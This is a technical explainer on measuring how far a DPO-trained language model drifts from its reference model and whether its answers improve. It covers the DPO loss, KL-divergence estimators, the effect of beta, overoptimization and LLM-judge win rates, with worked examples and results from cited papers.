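# Measuring drift and true quality in direct preference optimization runs

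## What a DPO run optimizes and what its logs leave out

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer that a rater preferred, and a rejected answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of training on the same kind of data. Much of DPO's appeal is that the model never has to generate text during training, but this also means that none of the numbers in a run's log measure anything the trained model wrote.

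### From RLHF to the DPO loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Seen this way it is a policy, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ stands for the probability it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. RLHF starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. They keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and fit a separate reward model $r$ to the preference pairs. Then they let the policy write answers and adjust it to maximize

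$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The second term penalizes drift. Its KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the policy. This average is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers the reference model would rarely give. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

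DPO rests on an algebraic fact about this objective. For any reward $r$, the best policy satisfies

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is a sum over all possible answers and far too expensive to estimate. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Now the standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only the difference between two rewards: the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other is $\sigma$ of that difference, with $\sigma$ the logistic function. Both answers share the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains involves only the probabilities that two language models give to two known answers, and the policy can fit the pairs directly. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for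 the rejected one, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(m)\right], \qquad m = \beta\left(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\right),$$

where $h(y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ is the log-ratio of the two models on an answer.

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so $m$ is zero for every pair and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Training raises $m$, which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Both answers can still become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger proportion. Pairs with the most negative $m$ get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because the model could degenerate without it.

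The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is tied to the reference model. According to *DPO Trainer*, the documentation page for DPO in Hugging Face's open-source TRL library, the default is 0.1 and higher values mean less deviation. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that shows how weak the tie is at 0.1. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen answer, a perfectly optimized policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. When 80 percent of raters prefer the chosen answer, the odds grow by a factor of 4 at $\beta = 1$ and by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million, at $\beta = 0.1$.

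In RLHF, $\beta$ multiplies a KL divergence that the trainer estimates during training. The DPO loss has no such term, only log-ratios on the two given answers, so $\beta$ is a setting that does not measure drift. Runs with the same $\beta$ can end up at very different distances from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports this for models of different sizes.

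The family takes its name from that paper's title. A direct alignment algorithm trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Two other members come up often, and both apply a different function to the same $m$. IPO (identity preference optimization) uses $(m-1)^2$, which rises again when $m$ exceeds 1. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO's inventors worried that DPO could learn under-regularized policies that always give the same answer. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge $\max(0, 1-m)$, which is zero once $m$ reaches 1, though the original *SLiC-HF* (2023) combined a ranking loss with a supervised term and needed no second copy of the starting model.

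### Two accuracies that can disagree

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ is the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive when the policy gives the answer more probability than the reference model does. The $m$ in the loss, called the reward margin, is therefore the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer. Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin.

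Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. It does not use the reference model. Chen and colleagues consider it the more practical of the two because users get samples from the policy, not from a ratio of two models. They do not recommend it as a measure of quality. It also depends on length, which is awkward because longer answers have lower probabilities and chosen answers tend to be longer.

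An invented pair, with $\beta = 0.1$, shows the two accuracies coming apart:

| | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −60 | −62 | −0.2 |
| Rejected answer | −50 | −57 | −0.7 |

The margin is −0.2 − (−0.7) = 0.5. Because it is positive, the pair counts as a success for implicit-reward accuracy, and its loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.474. But the policy is still $e^5$, or about 150, times more likely to produce the rejected answer than the chosen one, so the pair counts as a failure for ranking accuracy. The rejected answer was $e^{10}$ times more likely under the reference model. Training has reduced that ratio, but the order flips only when the margin exceeds 1.0.

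The table also shows that the chosen answer became less likely, by a factor of about seven. The loss does not reflect this because it depends only on the difference between the two rows. Probabilities sum to one, so some other answers must have become more likely, but nothing computed on this pair can identify them.

### Overoptimization and the gold measure

Before DPO existed, RLHF researchers had found that a policy trained for long enough against a reward model starts to exploit the ways the model fails to capture what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold-standard" reward model instead of humans to label preferences. They trained a proxy reward model on those labels, optimized policies against the proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. As the policy moved away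 from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell.

This pattern is called overoptimization, although some definitions are stricter than others. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term only when more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. Rafailov and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, also include a plateau in true reward. The wider definition is more useful for deciding when to stop a run, since training that adds drift without improving quality is already not worth continuing.

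The idea needs some care when applied to DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. The 2024 paper concedes that reward hacking "is not well-defined" for such methods, but one can still ask whether the training objective keeps improving while true quality stalls or falls. In the original DPO paper, win rates dipped slightly late in training, and Rafailov and colleagues asked, as a question for future work, whether this was overoptimization. The later sweeps suggest that the decline can be much larger.

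Any claim about true quality needs a gold measure, meaning whatever stands for true quality in a given study. Human raters are the obvious choice, but they are expensive. In a synthetic experiment, the gold measure can be the model that produced the labels. For example, the DPO paper used a sentiment classifier both to label the pairs and to grade the results on one task, continuing movie reviews in a positive tone. There was no such ground truth for summarization and dialogue, so the paper used GPT-4 as a judge, whose reliability has to be checked separately.

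### What the log contains

RLHF provides measures of drift and quality with little extra work, because the algorithm has to sample answers from the policy and score them to compute an update. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the TRL page for proximal policy optimization (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF), lists the mean KL divergence from policy to reference model and the mean reward-model score among its logged metrics. The trainer also prints a few sample answers with their scores at intervals, so that a person can read them. The score is still only a proxy for quality. To check that their own PPO run had worked, the TRL developers used a measure that was not in the log. They had GPT-4o mini judge the answers, which gave a preferred rate of 64.7 percent, against 33.0 percent for the model before PPO.

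TRL's DPO trainer logs the loss, the average implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers, the margin between them, the implicit-reward accuracy, and the average log-probabilities of both kinds of answer, along with training details such as the learning rate and gradient norm. It computes all the model statistics on answers from the dataset. These include entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token predictions are. The DPO log therefore gives the policy's entropy on dataset answers, whereas the PPO log estimates it from the policy's own samples. The DPO log omits ranking accuracy, which can't be reconstructed from the two average log-probabilities because it requires a comparison within each pair.

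A sample log in the DPO guide from Thinking Machines, the company behind the Tinker training library, has much the same entries. About 8 percent of the way through the run, the loss is 0.684, barely below its starting value, and the average implicit rewards are 0.054 for chosen answers and 0.032 for rejected ones. The log gives the margin as 0.0021, but the guide defines the margin as the average difference between those rewards, which would be 0.021, ten times as much. Libraries may scale margins differently, so it helps to check the scaling before comparing them.

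In the pipeline that the DPO paper describes, the reference model writes both answers in each pair, so the data begin as samples from the model that training starts from. As training changes the policy, those answers become less representative of what it would write. The paper also notes that in practice developers would rather reuse public datasets, and those answers may come from a different model entirely. Holding back part of the dataset for evaluation can reveal that the policy has memorized its training pairs, but it does not fix this mismatch, because the held-out answers were not sampled from the current policy either.

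The log doesn't measure whether the policy's own answers have improved, and it gives only a partial measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. If developers trained the reference model on the chosen answers, the average log-ratio on those answers roughly equals minus the forward KL, the divergence measured over text that the reference model would write, as Rafailov and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper. A falling chosen reward is then a sign of drift, but it doesn't show what the policy now writes in place of those answers.

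### Measuring after the run

Measuring drift and true quality requires samples from the model, which DPO training does not generate. The same set of samples can be used for both measurements, which gives the steps a natural order.

1. Save checkpoints during training, and often enough. TRL's default is one every 500 steps. The 2024 overoptimization paper trained for one epoch on 92,000 pairs in batches of 128, which comes to about 720 steps, so the default would have left a single checkpoint before the end. The paper used four evenly spaced intermediate ones, and many of its runs had their best win rate at the first of them. The DPO paper evaluated its sentiment runs every 100 steps.

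2. Have each checkpoint answer a fixed set of held-out prompts. The 2024 paper used 256 prompts, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer and a sampling temperature of 1.0. The temperature matters for drift, because any other value changes the distribution that the answers come from. Not everyone holds the prompts out: Chen and colleagues measured win rates on 500 responses to prompts from the training set, which tests the policy on familiar ground.

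3. Score every sampled answer under both models. This means running the text through the policy and through the reference model, adding up the token log-probabilities under each, and subtracting. The average difference estimates the reverse KL, the divergence from policy to reference over the policy's own answers, though better estimators exist than the plain average. The log-ratio is the same one that sits inside the implicit reward. Only the author of the answer has changed.

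4. Put the same answers before a judge, next to a fixed baseline answer for each prompt. The baseline can be a human-written summary or the chosen answer from the dataset. The share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's answer is the win rate. In the 2024 paper the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the order of the two answers varied at random, because judges can favour a position.

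Plotting each checkpoint's win rate against its drift then shows the run as a path. The reference model belongs on the same plot, with zero drift by definition and a win rate that training has to beat. Rafailov and colleagues argued in the DPO paper for reading drift and win rate together, because a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL is not necessarily an improvement. Measuring a single run at five checkpoints on 256 prompts takes only 1,280 answers, compared with a training set of 92,000 pairs.

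## Estimating KL divergence from samples drawn after training

The simplest estimate of reverse KL, the usual measure of drift, is the mean log-ratio from step 3 above. Researchers have proposed two refinements, one of which can make the estimate noisier. Most of the claims below come from short derivations, and in one simulation study researchers tested the estimators on a DPO run.

### Two directions of divergence

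As before, $h(y)$ is the log of the policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's. For a prompt $x$, the reverse KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, h(y),$$

and the forward KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, h(y).$$

Reverse and forward KL both average the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, but with opposite signs and different weights. Reverse KL weights each answer by how often the policy generates it, and forward KL by how often the reference model does. Neither can be negative. Both are measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and a checkpoint's KL is averaged over prompts.

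The two directions can differ greatly. Suppose training makes the policy give one odd answer half the time, when the reference model gives it with probability $e^{-100}$, and otherwise leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged. The reverse KL is then 49.3 nats and the forward KL only 0.69. If the policy instead drops half of what the reference model would write and gives the rest twice as often, the reverse KL is 0.69 nats and the forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL therefore rises sharply when the policy writes new text but only slightly when it loses variety. It is the usual choice because RLHF penalizes it and because it describes the text that users of the trained model will get.

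Not all papers use "forward KL" and "reverse KL" the same way. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) uses "forward KL" for the average over the policy's own samples, which is the reverse KL here. It helps to check which model generated the samples before comparing figures from two papers.

Neither sum can feasibly be computed exactly, so we estimate them from samples. The probability of a single answer is easy to compute, since it is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each next token. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of exactly 100 tokens, and each sum covers answers of every length. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the problem is provably hard even for nondeterministic finite-state models, which are much simpler.

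### Three estimators on a one-token answer

Suppose an answer is a single token, either A or B. The policy gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5. With only two possible answers, we can compute the KL divergence exactly in both directions. The reverse KL is 0.368 nats and the forward KL is 0.511 nats. The table shows each estimator's value after one sample from the policy.

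| Sampled token | Policy | Reference | Plain average | k3 | Rao-Blackwellized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.588 | 0.143 | 0.368 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.609 | 2.391 | 0.368 |
| Variance | | | 0.4345 | 0.4545 | 0 |

The **plain Monte Carlo average** is the mean of $h$ over $M$ answers sampled from the policy. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true reverse KL, here $0.9 \times 0.588 - 0.1 \times 1.609 = 0.368$. Its variance is the variance of $h$ divided by $M$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many answers.

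The true divergence is never negative, but a plain estimate can be, as it is here whenever the sample is B. In a real run with $\beta = 0.1$, Kruzhilov used the plain average and got −0.0033 nats per token after the first epoch, then small positive values that rose to 0.0083 by the sixth. A negative estimate like this means the drift is too small to distinguish from zero with that many samples.

**Schulman's non-negative version.** In 2020 John Schulman proposed averaging

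$$h(y) + e^{-h(y)} - 1$$

instead, an estimator that usually goes by the name k3. The added term $e^{-h}-1$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, minus one. Averaged over the policy's answers, that ratio is $\sum_y \pi_\theta\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}} = 1$, so the added term averages to zero and the estimator stays unbiased. And since $e^{-h}$ is never less than $1-h$, no single reading can be negative.

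Statisticians call an added term like this a control variate. It reduces noise if it tends to be high when $h$ is low and if it isn't too noisy itself. Amini and colleagues show that the covariance of the two is minus the sum of the reverse and forward KL. From this it follows that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{k3}) = \frac{1}{M}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(h) + \mathrm{Var}(e^{-h}) - 2\,(\mathrm{KL}_{\text{reverse}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{forward}})\Big).$$

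k3 has lower variance than the plain average only if the variance of the ratio is less than twice the sum of the two divergences. In the example, the variance of the ratio is 1.778 and twice the sum is 1.758, so k3 is slightly noisier. Multiplying the added term by a weight other than 1 can reduce k3's variance. The best weight is the sum of the two divergences divided by the variance of the ratio, which is about 0.49 here. On a real model, the developer has to estimate this weight from a pilot sample.

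**The Rao-Blackwellized estimator.** Amini and colleagues propose a third method, which relies on the fact that a language model reveals more than the probability of the token it happened to sample. At every position it produces a full distribution over the vocabulary. The steps are:

1. Sample an answer from the policy.
2. Run both models over it and keep their next-token distributions at every position, including the one where the answer ends.
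3. At each position, compute the exact KL divergence between the two distributions by summing over the vocabulary.
4. Add up these values along the answer, then average over answers.

The result is unbiased, and it can't be negative because every term in it is an exact divergence. In the one-token example, it is always 0.368. With longer answers, some noise remains because the next-token divergences depend on which earlier tokens the policy sampled.

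Summing over the vocabulary adds little computation. Both models already compute the full distributions to score the answer, and Amini and colleagues show that the sum does not change the asymptotic running time. But the developer needs access to those distributions, so an inference server that returns only the probabilities of the sampled tokens is not enough.

Amini and colleagues also state a theorem that this estimator's variance never exceeds that of the plain average. This is a standard result for a single position, but it can fail for a whole answer because later tokens can offset earlier ones. If we extend the example so that A ends the answer and B is always followed by a token C, to which the reference model gives a probability of only 1/9, both complete answers have a log-ratio of 0.588 and the plain average has no variance. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator gives 0.368 after A and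 2.565 after B. Such exact offsetting is contrived, and the estimator may well be less noisy on most real models, but this needs to be tested.

### What changes with longer answers

Now suppose an answer consists of 100 independent tokens like the first one. Both the reverse KL and the variance of the plain estimate add up over the tokens, giving a KL of 36.8 nats and a variance of 43.45. The estimate therefore has a standard deviation of 6.6 nats for a single answer and 0.41 nats when averaged over 256 answers. Relative to the KL, the standard deviation is much smaller for the 100-token answer than for the single token. The estimate from one answer is negative only if at least 27 of the 100 tokens are B, and the policy produces about ten.

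The variance of k3 depends heavily on how the code applies the formula. If the code computes k3 at each token and adds up the results, the variance is 45.45, about the same as for the plain average. If it applies the formula to the log-ratio of the whole answer, the variance is about $10^{44}$. The ratio $e^{-h}$ still averages to one, but nearly all of that average comes from answers that the reference model writes often and the policy almost never writes, and no realistic sample contains them. In a typical sample every ratio is close to zero, so k3 comes out about one nat below the plain average. The error a developer would see is therefore modest, at about one nat in 37, but a thousand more samples would not remove it.

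### A test on a fine-tuned GPT-2

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on the movie-review task from the original DPO paper. They took a GPT-2 model already trained to write movie reviews and trained it with DPO on 5,000 examples. For each prompt, they sampled four continuations and had a sentiment classifier label all six pairs. They then took 512 prompts from the evaluation set, each the first two to eight tokens of a review, and sampled 4,000 continuations per prompt from the trained model. They split these into small groups to see how much an estimate would vary between samplings.

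| Estimator | Mean estimate (nats) | Standard deviation, 1 answer per prompt | 5 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| k3 with a fitted weight | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator did best. It had about half the variance of the plain average, so it was as precise with five answers per prompt as the plain average was with ten. Fitting the control variate's weight brought no visible gain, and neither did the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which also uses the policy's own probabilities.

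k3 did badly. Its standard deviation was some sixteen times that of the plain average, and its mean was too low although the estimator is unbiased on paper. Amini and colleagues attribute the shortfall to numerical instability in computing the ratio. The table allows a second explanation. Both estimators used the same samples, so the gap of 0.48 nats between them means that the average ratio came out at 0.52 instead of 1. A sample that misses most of the rare answers with huge ratios would produce this. The trouble was worst for neutral and negative prompts, where the original model often writes a negative review and the DPO-trained model seldom does. DPO aims to make rejected answers rare, so other DPO runs are likely to create the same conditions.

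The plain average is precise enough to place checkpoints on a plot. With one answer to each of 512 prompts, it had a standard deviation of 0.16 on a value of 6.76, or 2.4 percent. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator's greater precision matters when drift is close to zero or prompts are few. The standard deviations exclude variation from the choice of prompts, because every repetition used the same 512. A different set could shift the figure for all the estimators alike.

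### What training libraries use

In 2025, Amini and colleagues reported that many open-source RLHF libraries, including trlX, OpenRLHF and HybridFlow, implement Schulman's control variate. They did not find the Rao-Blackwellized estimator in any of these libraries or in TRL.

Amini and colleagues also point out that the PPO code in TRL and trlX underestimates the reverse KL on average. For efficiency, PPO takes several update steps on one batch of answers, so a slightly older version of the policy generated them. The code reweights the answers to match the current policy, but the log-ratio it averages still compares the older version with the reference model. The expected result is therefore the reverse KL minus the divergence between the current policy and the older one. They explain why this still works for training, where PPO separately keeps the two versions close together.

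Drawing new samples from each saved DPO checkpoint avoids the problem. Reusing one checkpoint's answers to measure the next checkpoint's drift would reintroduce it.

DPO training doesn't require any of these estimators. Kruzhilov used TRL's DPO trainer for some of the 2026 experiments and computed the KL separately, taking the plain average over eight answers to each of 256 validation prompts. The plain average is a sound default for measurement after training if the developer reports a standard error with it. When there are several answers per prompt, the standard error should be computed from the spread of the prompt averages, because eight answers to one prompt give less information about the average across prompts than one answer to each of eight prompts. The main advantage of k3 is that it can't go negative, which may matter during training but has little value for a reported figure.

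### Why logged chosen log-probabilities are no substitute

The chosen rewards in a DPO log are also log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, but on dataset answers instead of the policy's own. Write $p_D$ for the distribution that the chosen answers come from. Adding and subtracting $\log p_D$ gives an exact identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_D}[h(y)] = \mathrm{KL}(p_D \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_D \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

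The logged average therefore compares the reference model's distance from the chosen answers with the policy's distance from them, and it does not include the reverse KL.

If developers fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen answers until it matched their distribution, the first term vanishes, leaving minus the forward KL. Rafailov and colleagues noted this approximation in the 2024 paper. Dividing the logged average chosen reward by $\beta$ gives an estimate of this quantity, so a value of −0.5 at $\beta = 0.1$ corresponds to a forward KL of about 5 nats. If the log contains raw log-probabilities instead, subtracting the reference model's average on the same answers gives the same estimate.

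The average should come from held-out pairs, as in the 2024 paper, because a policy that has memorized its training answers will give them unusually high probability. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this approximate forward KL and found that they rose and fell much as they had against the KL used earlier. In their data, then, win rates improved as the chosen reward fell, up to a point, and worsened as it fell further.

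The sign of the logged average chosen reward is a quick check on the approximation. A KL divergence can't be negative, so under the approximation the average chosen reward can't be positive. In the Thinking Machines log described earlier, it was 0.054. Sampling noise aside, the policy was closer to the chosen answers at that point than the reference model was, and the value is not minus a forward KL. The approximation can fail even when the reference model wrote every answer in the dataset, because raters picked the better of two answers, and the answers they picked differ from the model's ordinary output.

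Even where the approximation holds, forward KL can miss the kind of change that matters most after DPO. In the earlier example of a policy that gives an odd answer half the time, the reverse KL was 49.3. The average log-ratio on reference-like text would be small, at −0.69, because the odd answer would appear only in samples from the policy.

### Temperature, length caps and units

A KL estimate depends on how the samples are drawn. Temperature sharpens or flattens a model's next-token probabilities before sampling, and at 1.0 it leaves them unchanged. At a temperature of 0.5, the one-token policy would produce A with probability 0.988 instead of 0.9. If the developer then scores the samples with the unmodified probabilities, the plain average comes to 0.561 nats instead of 0.368. This average is not a KL divergence between two models, because the probabilities used for sampling differ from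 those used for scoring. The average would be 0.588 if the developer always took the most likely token, or if they discarded unlikely tokens before sampling and the cutoff removed B.

There are two ways to keep sampling and scoring consistent. Sampling and scoring at temperature 1.0 measures how far the models themselves have moved apart. Applying users' temperature setting to both models, when sampling and when scoring, measures the drift those users would see, which is 0.627 in the example. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator is less sensitive to a temperature mismatch because it computes each next-token divergence exactly, but the preceding text would still come from the wrong distribution.

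A length cap makes the estimate too low on average. If generation stops at 512 tokens, the estimate leaves out the divergence at later positions, which is zero or positive in expectation. The error is negligible if nearly all answers end before the cap, but it can be large if training has made the policy write much longer answers, which is also when a developer would most like to detect the change. Reporting the share of answers that hit the cap lets readers judge the size of the error. The sum should also include the log-ratio of the end-of-answer token, because omitting it removes part of the evidence that the policy has learned to stop sooner or later than the reference model.

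Papers also report KL in different units. Amini and colleagues report 6.76 nats per answer, while Kruzhilov's tables give KL per token, so comparing them requires knowing the answer lengths. If DPO lengthens answers from 100 tokens to 200 and the per-token divergence stays at 0.368 nats, the per-answer divergence doubles from 36.8 to 73.6 nats. The RLHF objective uses the per-answer figure. The per-token figure is useful for comparing runs with different answer lengths, but it hides drift toward longer answers.

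There are also two ways to compute a per-token average. For example, one answer might have 50 tokens and a log-ratio of 30, and another 450 tokens and a log-ratio of 45. Dividing the total log-ratio by the total length gives 0.15 nats per token, whereas averaging the two answers' per-token rates gives 0.35. Reporting the per-answer average together with the mean length avoids most of the confusion.

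### Beta does not measure drift

Even as a way to rank DPO runs by drift, $\beta$ is unreliable. Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, using a preference dataset called HelpSteer3. The learning rate was the same in every run and only $\beta$ varied. These are some of the reverse KL values, taken from each run at the epoch where it separated held-out pairs best:

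| $\beta$ | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL per token (nats) | 0.042 | 0.353 | 1.00 | 0.540 | 0.130 | 0.019 |

Drift rises with $\beta$ at first and then falls. A run with $\beta = 0.075$, which is not in the table, ended with a drift of 0.066, close to the drift for a $\beta$ 150 times smaller.

The explanation lies in the slope of the loss. Let $\Delta = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, which is the reward margin without the factor $\beta$. The DPO loss pushes $\Delta$ upward with a force of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is $\beta/2$ at the start of training. If $\beta$ is tiny, the force is too weak to move the policy much in the available time. If $\beta$ is large, the policy moves quickly but the force fades as soon as $\beta\Delta$ reaches a few units, which happens at a small $\Delta$. Drift is greatest in between. Kruzhilov models this by assuming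 that training stalls once the force drops below some threshold $\tau$. A run then stops at

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right),$$

which has its peak at $\beta \approx 4.6\,\tau$, while for $\beta$ below $2\tau$ the policy should barely move at all. A threshold of about 0.0006 fits the sweep. Since Kruzhilov estimated the threshold from that same sweep, the fit describes the curve and doesn't confirm the model independently.

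The sweep used plain stochastic gradient descent, where the effect is easiest to see. AdamW, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes to the gradients, hides much of the effect until $\beta$ is very small. Around the common default of 0.1, the familiar rule that higher $\beta$ gives less drift held in this sweep. But even there, $\beta$ only predicts which of several otherwise identical runs will drift more. Learning rate, training time, model size and the choice of loss also change how far a policy drifts, and Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO for the same $\beta$.

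The loss does not measure KL divergence either, because it depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$. A run with half the $\beta$ and twice the $\Delta$ has the same loss. Kruzhilov trained such pairs by raising the learning rate as $\beta$ went down. On UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, runs with $\beta$ of 0.01 and 0.02 finished with validation losses of 0.5210 and 0.5219. Their KL values were 0.814 and 0.278 nats per token, and their length-corrected win rates, as scored by an LLM judge, differed by about 14 percentage points. On HelpSteer3, a pair with similarly close losses differed about tenfold in KL. The losses matched less closely on a noisier dataset, where they differed by up to 0.03 early in training. All the models were small and trained through low-rank adapters, which update only a small fraction of the weights, so the exact ratios may not hold for larger runs.

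### Equal KL does not mean equal quality

The same KL can accompany better or worse quality, as the one-token example shows. If the policy's probabilities are swapped, so that it gives A 0.1 and B 0.9, the reverse KL is still 0.368 nats. If A is the correct answer, the original policy is much better than the reference model and the swapped one is much worse. KL also counts changes unrelated to quality, such as a new greeting or a preference for bullet points. Averaged over prompts, it can't distinguish 5 nats on every prompt from 50 nats on a tenth of them and zero on the rest.

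In a separate RLHF experiment, Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain estimator and 18 with the Rao-Blackwellized one, over a range of $\beta$, and plotted average reward against KL. Models trained with the Rao-Blackwellized estimator made up 76 percent of those for which no other model had a higher reward at the same or a lower KL.

KL does limit how much a policy can have improved. The theory paper from September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derives such a limit in a stylized model and uses it to ask how much drift a preference dataset can justify. The true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy may move at most $K$ nats from the reference model, and it learns about the rewards only from $M$ pairwise comparisons. A parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, is the share of all answers that suit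 a given prompt. The average gain in true reward is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

One term in the minimum holds because shifting probability among answers by $K$ nats can't raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt, and the best of $n$ random draws grows only like $\sqrt{2\log n}$. The paper also constructs datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound, even with noisy preference labels.

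So the best KL budget grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons, and ten times as much data raises it by only about 2.3 nats. Setting the budget lower leaves some of the possible gain unused, and setting it higher risks overoptimization.

The paper's experiments support the part about data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold measure and labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from which smaller models learned proxy rewards. Best-of-$N$ sampling then drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt from a fixed model and kept the one with the highest proxy reward. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992, against 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$. $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels for that proxy were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted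 better than $\log M$ by a statistically significant margin.

The experiments included no policy training or human preferences, and the paper leaves both to future work. The largest best-of-$N$ setting also corresponds to only about 8 nats per answer, and DPO runs can go far beyond that. For the 61,054 training pairs in UltraFeedback, the data term $\log(1+2pM)$ is at most 11.7 nats, and Kruzhilov's run, at 0.814 nats per token, would reach that within the first 15 tokens of an answer. This doesn't prove that the run went too far, because in the theory all of a policy's KL comes from picking better answers, while a DPO policy's KL also comes from changes in wording, format and length.

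## LLM-judge win rates as a substitute for true quality

Drift alone can't show whether a checkpoint's answers have improved. For that, developers usually compute a win rate against a fixed baseline. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, justify it with two conditions for any evaluation based on preferences. If the policy and the baseline each have only one possible answer, the score should rise with the probability that a rater prefers the policy's. And in general, each comparison should count in proportion to how often its prompt and its two answers occur. They prove that only one kind of score meets both conditions:

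$$W = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim b}\left[\,p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\,\right],$$

where $b$ is the baseline's distribution over answers and $p$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y_0$. The proof also admits versions that apply a fixed increasing function to $p$. Implicit-reward accuracy and ranking accuracy fail the second condition, because they weight answers by how often they appear in the dataset and the policy may hardly ever write them.

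If true quality means what people prefer, the $p$ in this formula is that of human raters. An LLM judge has a different $p$, and researchers measure the difference by having judges and people compare the same pairs of answers.

### How to compute a win rate

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, a widely used public benchmark. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer a fixed set of 805 instructions, chosen to represent what users typed into the web demo of an early chat model. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads each pair of answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Two good checks on any implementation are that swapping the model and the baseline should turn a win rate of 30 percent into 70, and that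 the baseline should score 50 percent against itself.

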